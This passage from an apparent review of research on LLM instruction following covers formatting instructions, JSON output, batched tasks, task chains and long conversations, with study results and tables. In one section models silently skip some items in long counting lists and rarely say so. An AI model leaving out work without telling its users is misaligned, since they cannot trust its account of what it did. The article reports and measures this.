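Some responses that most users would have been happy with counted as failures because the verifier applied an instruction meant for one task to the whole response. One prompt asked o4-mini for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and has no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and went on to the summary, so the verifier marked the response as a failure. Another prompt asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points, followed by an arithmetic problem. The model gave three names but used four dashes in its arithmetic working,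 so the verifier counted seven bullets.

Cases like these are common. Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model got the second task right but broke an instruction it had followed without that task, and classified 169 of them as following the instruction in one part of the response and breaking it in another. Some are real failures, such as when DeepSeek used two commas in its arithmetic after a prompt had banned commas from the whole response. But many of the instructions were written for the first task alone, so the drops in the table probably overstate how much a second task weakens instruction following. This could also explain part of the difference between instruction types. Any second task moves the end of the response, which can break an instruction about how to end it, but a word banned from an essay is unlikely to come up in an arithmetic problem.

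Mittal also tested a prompt that labeled the instruction as important at the top and ended with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. However, this prompt also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one task, and the instruction clearly applied to it. A separate experiment with one to five instructions varied only the closing reminder, which raised the all-satisfied rate by only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. A reminder adds just one sentence to the prompt and is worth trying, but the evidence that it solves the problem is weak.

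### The fall from 93% to 27%

According to Mittal's abstract, one model's accuracy on the main task, GSM8K, dropped from 93% to 27% when the prompt contained a formatting instruction. But the 93% is o4-mini's accuracy on single problems without an instruction, and the 27% is its accuracy on chains of three problems with an instruction. On single problems, the instruction lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%.

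Mittal didn't test chains of problems without an instruction, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining drop comes from the chaining. If a chain counts as correct only when all three answers are right, 93.3% accuracy per problem would already mean 81% accuracy per chain.

The 27% on chains of three is also strange because o4-mini scored 54% on chains of five. Both the extra load and the output limit of 2,048 tokens, which also had to cover o4-mini's intermediate thinking, should hurt longer chains more. A scoring error is possible, since the program takes the last number in a response as the answer.

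The like-for-like comparisons show a smaller effect. With a formatting instruction, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points on single arithmetic problems and by 6 to 10 points on MMLU, but by less than one point on trivia. Some of the MMLU drop may come from scoring. If a response doesn't state its answer in a standard phrase, the scoring program takes the first capital letter from A to D, which can easily be the wrong answer when the instruction is to write everything in capitals.

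### Instructions the model has already followed

An added instruction can conflict with the main task, as when a 50-word limit leaves no room for the working. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids such conflicts. They gave 21 models problems in mathematics, coding and multi-hop question answering, which requires combining several facts. From each correct response, they derived five instructions that the response already followed, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. If a solution used a system of equations, the new prompt asked for one. They then ran the model again with the five instructions added and measured the share of problems it still solved, which they call SustainScore.

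The table shows four of the models, with all figures in percent:

| Model | IFEval | Code accuracy without added instructions | Mathematics still solved | Questions still answered | Code still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 77.1 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 77.1 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |

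The four models have the same code accuracy, which is suspicious, and nearly the same IFEval score. Yet GPT-4.1 mini lost half of its correct programs when the prompt asked for features those programs already had, while Claude lost 7%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from either benchmark.

Part of the loss would occur even if the added instructions didn't interfere with the main task. The test starts from problems that a model solved once, including some that it solved by luck, and any change to the prompt can turn a lucky success into a failure. Problems that the model failed at first and would now solve don't count. Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to the same length as the prompts with instructions, without adding any, which gives a way to estimate this effect. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the reworded problems.

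The loss from rewording alone, which Qi and colleagues call negligible, averages 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points that the same models lost with the five instructions. The instructions themselves therefore account for a loss of about 3 to 8 points in mathematics, depending on the model. Claude's loss of 3.3 points in mathematics is within the range that rewording alone produced in other models. The losses in coding and question answering are larger, but those tasks have no control for rewording.

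In another test, eight models had to include 1 to 16 keywords from their own earlier solutions to mathematics problems. They included more than 94% of the keywords, the only figure a test like IFScale would record, but solved only about 84% of the problems. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts words and the other whole problems. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and rewording probably accounts for several points of the total loss.

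Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found that some had the right solution in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as an answer without its unit. Models that reason step by step made this error more often, while models that answer directly more often got the reasoning wrong. A missing unit can break a customer's software, but it doesn't mean the model has become worse at mathematics.

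### Asking for JSON

The most common added instruction in software is probably a request for a machine-readable format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) was an early study of how much this request lowers performance. It asked models to put their reasoning and their answer in separate fields. Later work has tried to identify what causes the loss. Developers can just ask for a format in the prompt, or also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

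Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX:

| Condition | Accuracy | Responses in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced by constrained decoding | 55.7% | 92.2% |

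Asking for a structured response lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Constrained decoding made far more responses valid and lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points, for a total loss of 5.8. A likely reason for the loss is that models show less of their working, since the structured response was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases.

The remedy is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call, as Lee and colleagues did. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Several models scored higher than they had in free text, so the second call probably corrected or clarified some answers as well as reformatting them. In writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality of Qwen3-32B's texts by 6.8 points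 with one call and by 0.5 points with two. The judge model gave similar scores when Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX markup, so the texts themselves had become worse.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, and they argue that constrained decoding itself can help. Suppose the model has finished its working and is about to write the correct answer $Y^*$. If $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step $t$, then blocking the others changes the probability of the correct answer to

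$$P_{\text{constrained}}(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*)$$

The probability can't fall, because each $Z_t$ is at most 1. In a letter puzzle, constrained decoding raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% with the same working. Part of this gain may come from answers that are easier to extract, since Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't find it.

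The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, and it doesn't cover the steps leading to that answer. Constrained decoding can greatly reduce accuracy when it cuts those steps short. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when software forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer field with a placeholder and never did the calculation.

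### Where the loss is small or absent

Without constrained decoding, average accuracy rose for three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano.

In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Haiku's accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% in JSON. This seems to contradict the earlier result for Haiku, but most of the drop came from truncated responses. The JSON had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, steps and checks, and 49% of Haiku's responses hit the output limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. With one field for reasoning, it did at least as well as in free text. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without any truncation, so elaborate formats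 can make weaker models less accurate.

Fan concludes that stronger models have capacity to spare, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both with and without JSON. However, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% in two later reruns of an elaborate JSON condition, compared with 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service. That may be right, but the drop is as large as the effects the study measures.

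The strongest evidence against a general loss in accuracy comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks with closely matched prompts for free text, JSON, XML and YAML, and report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, format had an effect in two of the 24 pairs, and chance alone would produce about one such result. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on one task, and YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on another.

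On StyleMBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests also remained stable as Harada and colleagues added style instructions. Rules about indentation and docstrings hardly affect what a program does. Qi and colleagues found larger losses with other types of instruction. When they added a single instruction, smaller models kept 87% of their correct programs if the instruction concerned structure but only 70% if it concerned keywords.

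Added instructions may still slightly reduce strong models' accuracy on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics when Fan asked for JSON, although the difference isn't statistically significant with 133 problems. *SciMIF* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were more accurate in most scientific fields without added instructions.

### Reasoning models

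Reasoning models already solve the problem before they format the answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, turning on a model's thinking improved accuracy with structured output in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Thinking didn't reliably help with writing. Yuan and colleagues found the reasoning model o3 less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

Thinking doesn't protect every model, though. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 models, most of them reasoning models, 420 mathematics problems with and without one to three added instructions:

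| Model | Accuracy without instructions | Accuracy with instructions | All instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.0% | 68.8% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.4% | 57.6% | 42.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.5% | 67.6% | 15.5% |

The four models are about the same size, and the first three are equally good at mathematics without instructions. The one that lost 14 points had learned to reason only by imitating another model's written solutions. This training may be part of the cause, but s1-32B also learned by imitation and lost only 2 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero kept its accuracy while ignoring most of the instructions, so a steady score on the main task doesn't show that a model can follow instructions while doing that task. Across the models, compliance was clearly higher on school arithmetic than on the hardest competition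 problems, which suggests that instruction-following scores from easy tasks are too optimistic.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made the cleanest comparison by running the same models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied by 0.6 to 3.5 points for five Qwen3 models. It raised that share by up to 3.3 points for three of four Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. Between 10% and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse, but the net differences were small because these changes mostly cancelled out.

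For the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on instructions that involve counting or overall structure, and lowered it by 8.5 points on those that require an exact local form, where one stray character means failure. Senthil Kumar chose these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same pattern. Much of the loss on exact forms coincided with changes in answer length, and it shrank to about 2 points among answers of similar length. Developers using small open models like these may do better with thinking on when they need a fixed number of sections and off when they need exact punctuation.

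## Prompts that contain several separate tasks

A word limit, a fixed closing phrase and a calculation all have to fit into one answer, so each can get in the way of the others. Many prompts instead ask for several answers that stand alone. Suppose a user sends this message:

1. Translate "The shop closes at six" into French.
2. Add 17, 26 and 8.
3. Is this review positive or negative? "The battery died after two days."

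The right answers are "Le magasin ferme à six heures", 51 and negative. A model that does each task perfectly alone can still go wrong here. It might skip the review, or give the answers in a different order, so that software reading them by position records 51 as the translation. It might also use content from one task in another, for example by adding the "six" in the first sentence to the sum and giving 57.

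If a prompt contains three separate tasks, correct answers to each can be placed one after another to form a correct response to the whole prompt. A model can therefore satisfy all three unless the prompt adds something like a limit on total length, and the combined response is no harder to write than its parts. So if the model gets a sum wrong more often in this prompt than when given the sum alone, the extra errors are a load effect in the model. If compliance drops when one paragraph must follow seven rules, however, the paragraph itself may be harder to write.

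### Related tasks can help each other

Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, built MTI Bench from 25 combined tasks with 200 examples each. Every example has two or three sub-tasks, such as putting shuffled sentences in order and then answering a question about the text. In 13 of the combined tasks the later sub-tasks depend on the earlier ones, and in the other 12 they are related but independent. The models, which also saw one worked example, either received the sub-tasks in separate calls or all in one call. The table shows how often they got every sub-task right, in percent:

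| Model | Dependent, separate calls | Dependent, one call | Independent, separate calls | Independent, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 25.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.9 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.0 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.5 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| Tulu 30B | 8.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The stronger models did better with everything in one call, which is the opposite of a load effect. Averaged over both groups, the gain was 12.1 points for GPT-4 and 9.3 for Llama 2 70B. (The abstract gives 12.4 and 7.3, but those figures subtract an average over all tasks from a score on the dependent tasks only.)

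Son and colleagues think that seeing the next sub-task gives the model clues about the current one. When they added the second instruction to the first call, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the first sub-task changed too little to explain much, rising from 44.6% to 46.3% for dependent tasks and falling from 36.7% to 36.0% for independent ones.

Of 107 examples that GPT-4 solved only in the single call, it had given no answer to 25% and several answers to 8% when it got the sub-tasks separately. This suggests that for about a third of these examples, the single call helped because it got the model to give exactly one answer. Only 9% showed the model planning ahead or using information from a later sub-task, and 58% showed no pattern.

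The advantage also disappeared for translation and summarisation, where one sub-task provides little information about the other. GPT-4's score for overlap with a reference text fell from 0.47 to 0.39 on the first sub-task and from 0.39 to 0.38 on the final one. MTI Bench is therefore good evidence that related tasks can share a prompt, but it provides little evidence about messages like the one with the shop, the sum and the battery.

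### Problems from one source and from several

Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) tested both cases without worked examples in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*. Their benchmark, ZeMPE, has 53,100 prompts built from 18 existing benchmarks, six for classification and twelve for reasoning. They published the work in 2025 under another title.

In the classification prompts, seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, labelled up to 100 texts at once, for example as positive or negative reviews. Average accuracy was 75.5% with one text per prompt and 72.3% with several. The models made similar kinds of errors in both cases, and the errors didn't clearly cluster at the start, middle or end of the list. For simple, uniform tasks, accuracy on single texts was therefore a close guide to accuracy on several, though about three points too high.

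For budget reasons, only GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were tested on the reasoning problems. When a prompt contained two, five or ten problems from the same benchmark, their accuracy was about the same as with one, though it usually fell slightly as the number grew. Accuracy was much lower when every problem in the prompt came from a different benchmark, such as a coin-flip puzzle, an arithmetic problem and a question about dates.

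Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on each benchmark's problems in the mixed prompts with accuracy on the same benchmark when the model saw one problem at a time. Accuracy was lower with mixed prompts in 81.7% of 540 comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the remaining 18.3%, by an average of 2.9 points. The average loss over all comparisons was about 10 points, and accuracy fell even when prompts contained only two or four problems.

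Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack real understanding. A more modest explanation is that mixed prompts also mix answer formats, since some of the benchmarks require yes or no, some a letter, and some a number or a word. A model that has just answered three multiple-choice questions may answer the fourth problem in the same format. The loss matters to users under either explanation, but specifying the format of each answer might fix it only if mixed formats are the cause.

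### Newer models

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated the test with reasoning models and reached opposite conclusions. A third study, *REST* (2025), supplied a method that joins several questions from benchmarks such as MATH-500 into one prompt, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on single questions.

*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found higher average accuracy with 15 questions per prompt (78.2%) than with one (75.0%), across 13 benchmarks and two reasoning models, one of them OpenAI's o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's accuracy rose from 79% to 83%. The models wrote far less intermediate thinking per question, and the paper's explanation is that they usually think too much.

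Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, also found that models thought less per question, but this often lowered accuracy. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Li and colleagues measured the baseline in fresh runs, so questions that the model had passed by luck during selection don't inflate the loss.

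They also tested complete benchmarks, including questions that the models often miss. The table shows accuracy in percent when each prompt contains one question and when it contains six random ones. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need a little common sense, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond, one | GPQA-Diamond, six | StrategyQA, one | StrategyQA, six |
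|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 47.7 | 32.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 |

Opus lost less than a point here. Each prompt contained fewer questions, and a complete benchmark includes some questions that the model gets wrong alone but right when they are grouped with others, which offsets part of the loss. Accuracy on the easy questions even rose, as in *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint*. But o1's gain on GPQA, a hard benchmark, doesn't fit this pattern, so the effect on hard questions seems to depend on the model.

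Li and colleagues traced the losses to the amount of thinking. Let $T(k)$ be the number of tokens of thinking a model spends on one question when the prompt contains $k$ of them. For the open models, the ratio to what it spends on the question alone roughly followed a power law:

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)}\approx k^{m}$$

The median $m$ was −0.54, so with ten questions, each got about 29% of the thinking it would have got alone, although nearly all responses stayed well within the context window. Easy and hard questions lost about the same proportion, which left enough thinking for the easy questions but often too little for the hard ones. For Qwen3.8 27B, whose losses were small, the median was −0.15, so each question got about 71%.

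As a check, they gave the models each question alone and cut off the thinking at the length it had reached when the questions were grouped. Accuracy again fell most on the questions that needed long thinking. The drop was larger than in the group, probably because cutting a model off abruptly harms accuracy more than having it plan a shorter line of thinking. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as distraction by the neighbouring questions.

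Each prompt in this study drew its questions from a single dataset, and Li and colleagues leave mixed subjects to future work. For unrelated tasks, the ten-point loss on ZeMPE is still the most direct measurement, but it comes from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B and doesn't establish whether current models have the same problem.

### When separate answers end up in one output

A prompt can set separate tasks and then ask for a single result, such as labeling each review in a list and reporting only the number of positive ones. One wrong label can make the total wrong.

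ZeMPE contains a version of this in which the models had to list the numbers of all texts with each label, instead of giving a label for each text. With the same texts and labels, accuracy fell by 12 points when the model listed the texts for every label in one response, and by 32 points when each label had its own prompt. Some of that larger drop comes from the scoring, since a text counted as correct only if the model put it in the right list and left it out of all the others. But the models also often placed one text under two labels or under none. When Wang and colleagues replaced each text with its correct label, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B made almost no mistakes, so the errors came from combining labelling with listing.

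*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt contained between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for one total or a set of counts. Every model had handled every item correctly when given it alone. Success declined slightly up to about 100 items and then fell sharply. No model exceeded 40% with 1,000 items, and all were below 20% with 2,000. The number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. Adding irrelevant text that more than doubled the length of each item hardly changed the results.

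Rare errors on individual items could add up to something like this collapse. If a model labels 99.9% of items correctly and its errors are independent and never cancel out, its total will be right for 90% of lists of 100 items, 37% of lists of 1,000 and 14% of lists of 2,000. But some models also got worse at labelling individual items. When the cheaper and open models had to list their individual answers first, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong items in the runs where it mislabelled any. Even in a list of 2,000, that is almost 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between five and six wrong items in such runs, which is closer to occasional errors.

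The model rarely skipped tasks, but when it did, it usually didn't say so. It left out some of the items in 171 of these 4,620 runs, almost always in lists of 500 or more, and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those 171.

### Several questions in one message

People who put several questions in one message usually want prose answers. For *Compound-QA* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote 1,500 such messages and human reviewers checked them. In one, the user asks why online learning spread so quickly and what effects it has had on society. A judge model compared each response with a reference answer written by GPT-4o. The newest of the nine open models tested, Qwen3-32B, matched or beat the reference in 76% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the subset, while an old 7B DeepSeek model did so in 8% to 13%.

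Those scores don't measure how much combining questions lowers performance, because they have no baseline with the questions asked separately. Hou and colleagues made that comparison for only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM2.5 7B. Both did substantially worse when the questions were asked together, but their answers were also much shorter, and the judge compared each part of a combined response with a reference written for that question alone. A user who asks three things at once may well prefer three short answers, so the test probably overstates the loss.

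They describe errors like those in the opening example: leaving out a question, blending the answers to two related questions, and drifting off topic. They don't report how often each occurred. In a separate test with three independent questions, the middle one usually got the worst answer, but the differences were only a few points.

### Chains of dependent steps

Tasks with separate outputs still depend on each other when each step uses the result of the one before. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 chains of two to six such steps. In the text-editing chains, for example, the model must insert, replace or delete words in a passage, each time starting from the result of the previous edit.

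Accuracy fell with every further step for all models, as it must when errors carry over. GPT-4's results (again the June 2023 version) show how this differs from a list of independent instructions. The third column gives the rate at which GPT-4 would have completed whole chains if it had missed steps independently:

| Task | Steps correct | Chains predicted | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 51% | 8% | 42.5% |
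| Questions and revisions | 68% | 18% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Security rules | 90% | 65% | 77% |

GPT-4 completed many more chains than the product predicts because its errors were concentrated in the same chains. One wrong edit makes the later ones wrong too, so a single mistake can count as three or four failed steps. The share of correct steps therefore understates how often the model gets a step right when the earlier ones are right. In a four-edit chain, getting each edit right 81% of the time when the input is correct would be enough to complete 42.5% of chains. On ManyIFEval, by contrast, the product was about right.

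SIFo counts a whole chain as successful if the last step is correct, which isn't quite reliable. Llama 3 70B passed this check in 18% of the text-editing chains, which each have at least three steps. If it had also got every earlier step right in the chains it passed, it would have averaged at least 0.54 correct steps before its first error, but the reported average is 0.40. Some chains must therefore have passed without a recorded correct answer for every earlier step.

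The paper also shows one instruction affecting how a model carries out another. When told to delete the word "the", Llama 3 70B also deleted "film", a word that appeared only in the next instruction. In another chain, a model told to change a password to "cosmos2024" changed an exhibition list from "galaxies" to "cosmos".

To make chains less like templates, Sun, Sakai and colleagues (2025) generated 271 sets of connected questions in *LoCt-Instruct*. The model picks its answers to each set from one shared pool of options, 16 for a set of four questions. GPT-4o, the best model, got every answer right in 65% of sets, compared with 74% for two graduate-level evaluators. The human figure rests on 50 attempts, so the nine-point gap, which Sun and colleagues call substantial, could be chance. The design also can't show an early error spreading, since a model that picks a wrong option for the second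 question can still pick the right one for the third.

### How far separate outputs weaken the charge

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether the tasks share an output. GPT-5.5 lost about 15 points when Vasileva gave it seven instructions, rather than one, for a short text. Claude Opus 5 lost half as much when a prompt contained ten hard science questions, and models often lost nothing on easy ones. The distinction holds even within a single document, where Goldstein and colleagues found that adding instructions for one section had little effect on how well strong models followed those for other sections.

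Overlap between the tasks' outputs doesn't explain everything, because Kutomanov found a load effect even for replacements that never touched the same word. Tasks with separate outputs also share thinking time.

For separate tasks, the per-instruction rate usually matters more than the all-satisfied rate, because a user who receives two correct answers out of three can still use those two. The drop in the all-satisfied rate from multiplying success rates therefore matters less. Single-instruction benchmarks predict the per-instruction rate fairly well when the tasks are few, short and similar, but less well when the tasks need long reasoning. They can't predict the result of a chain of tasks or a total without a calculation like those above.

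So the evidence narrows the criticism of single-instruction benchmarks, but mostly for prompts unlike the ones companies write. In the Aperica prompt, nearly every rule governs the same short reply. Developers can also split separate tasks across calls, but they can't separate a word limit from the reply it governs. Li and colleagues suggest giving a step that needs long reasoning its own call and grouping the easy ones. On GPQA-Diamond, grouping questions by how well they had been answered alongside others cut Claude Opus 5's output by 24% and its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

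## Instructions in long contexts and long conversations

A developer can move a hard science question into its own call, but a standing rule has to stay in the prompt for as long as it might apply, while documents, tool results and earlier replies accumulate around it. Aperica's fixed refusal for off-topic requests, for example, might first apply at a user's fortieth message. On long-context benchmarks, some models can now find one sentence in a text as long as several novels, but finding a sentence on request is a different task from obeying it.

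### Finding a fact and following a rule

Suppose one page of a 300-page staff manual gives the storage room code and another forbids staff to email door codes. A user who asks for the code has specified what to find, but a request to answer a contractor's email about getting into the storage room doesn't mention the rule. The model has to recall the rule without a cue, recognise that it applies, and follow it while writing the reply. It might send the code even if it could quote both pages when asked.

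Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal applied the idea to formatting instructions that the prompt states explicitly. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model acts on something from earlier in the interaction when a later situation calls for it. Strong reasoning models did this more often, but some tended to give reminders whether or not they were needed. Models also struggled when the situation contained no explicit cue. A test needs some situations that don't call for a reminder, because otherwise a model that always gives one would get full marks.

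### Long-context retrieval

Early results were poor, according to Kutomanov's survey of the field. Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of the prompt, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. RULER (2024) tested 17 models whose developers all advertised support for 32,000 tokens. Almost all the models could find a single inserted sentence, but only half did well on the full set of tasks at that length. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, so models had to connect the two by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models fell below half of their accuracy on short texts.

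Current models do much better, at least when the question and the text share words. In a second experiment with the same five models, Eliav used a program to generate facts about 8,780 imaginary solar systems, guilds and creatures, so the facts could not have been in any model's training data. The models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text in one of four formats, then answered questions such as what the star in the Flasb system is called. With up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98% to 100% of these questions correctly in every format.

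Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could take the longest texts. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini scored between 93% and 100% and Sonnet between 67% and 87%, depending on the format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38% with plain text but at least 82% with the other formats. Longer texts also contain more stars and guilds for the model to confuse, so length isn't the only thing that changes.

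Eliav also asked questions that contained a mistake, such as whether a star is 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gives 412. The models rarely agreed with the wrong value, but they often declined to answer. The table shows how often, in percent:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
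| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 13 | 36 | – | – |

At 64,000 tokens, Haiku found nearly every fact when asked for it directly, but it declined 70% of requests to check a stated value. Checking a value is much closer to retrieval than following a rule is, because the question still names the star. If a near-perfect retrieval score doesn't predict success even on this task, it is weak evidence that a model will follow a rule somewhere in the same text.

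### Repeating the rules at the end

Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, tried to measure finding instructions separately from following them. They took 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long, and inserted up to six instructions between the questions. For example, one instruction limits all later responses to four sentences, and another requires every sentence to start with the letter S. Each instruction applies until the conversation ends, and a verifier checks every reply.

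The average per-instruction rate of three models fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Epstein and colleagues then ran the test again with all the instructions so far repeated at the end of the prompt, which raised the rate by 22.3 points on average:

| Model | Instructions where they first appeared | Also repeated at the end | Share of misses that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
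| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

Claude followed nearly all of these instructions when they were listed together at the end, so most of its misses came from failing to use instructions scattered over earlier turns. Gemini still missed a quarter of the instructions when given the complete list, and better retrieval would not have fixed those misses.

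The last column is an upper limit on how many misses came from failing to find an instruction, because repetition also puts the rules next to the reply, gathers them into one list and signals that they still apply. That signal would help a model that had found a rule but taken it to be out of date. All three models date from 2024, so the shares may be quite different today. Repeating the rules is still easy to try, and it involves much more than the general closing reminder that Mittal tested, which added at most six points.

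### One rule over fifty turns

A conversation also contains the model's own earlier replies, which can serve as examples. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark named VerIFY. The user's first message gives one instruction, such as to answer in bullet points or never to use a certain word. Up to 49 prewritten exchanges follow, then a final question, and a verifier checks the model's answer to it. Because the exchanges are prewritten, the researchers could make the earlier replies all follow the instruction, make them all break it, or leave them as they were in the source.

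The four models tested, the largest of them Llama 3 70B, complied most when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and much less when they had broken it. The earlier replies mattered more than whether the instruction appeared in every user message, only in the first one, or nowhere. When the earlier replies complied, the two smaller models did about as well without the instruction as with it, so they must have been copying the pattern. A long run of compliant replies is therefore weak evidence that such a model is still using the instruction. It may only be copying earlier replies, which stops working once one of them breaks the instruction.

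Robinette and colleagues tested the effect of such a slip by writing conversations in which every reply followed the instruction except one, five turns before the end. Gemma 2 27B then followed the instruction in 74% of 10-turn conversations but only 32% of 50-turn ones. For instructions about style, its rate fell from 84% to under 2%. This model also did worse on style in longer conversations generally, so the slip wasn't the only cause. Gemma 7B stayed between 55% and 58% at every length.

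The remedy was again to repeat the instruction, this time only after a reply that broke it. Each repetition adds about 30 tokens, and the method raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance rate in 50-turn conversations from 32% to 76%. A developer can do the same for any rule that a verifier can check, but checking a rule about tone would require running a judge model after every reply.

Even the 50-turn conversations contained fewer than 5,000 tokens on average, less than a tenth of the length at which Eliav's models still found nearly every fact. The comparison is loose because Robinette and colleagues used older and smaller models. But a conversation with many turns can evidently cause trouble even when its text is short.

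### Several rules, added over time

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, let the models write every reply. They collected 1,446 instructions from real conversations, such as to be snarky or to avoid pronouns, and gave some of them to 11 models in 50-turn conversations about everyday matters. A reply counts as a success only if it follows every instruction then in force. The table shows how far the success rate fell between the first turn and the last:

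| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, such as just over 11% for one instruction, which seem to be the best model's results.

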